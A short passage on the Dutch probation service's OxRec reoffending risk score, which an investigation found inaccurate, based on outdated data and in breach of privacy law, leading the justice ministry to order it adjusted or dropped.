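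Existing law can lead to a serious review of a risk score. Dutch probation officers used a reoffending score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year until an investigation found that it misjudged risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the justice ministry told the probation service to adjust the tool or stop using it.
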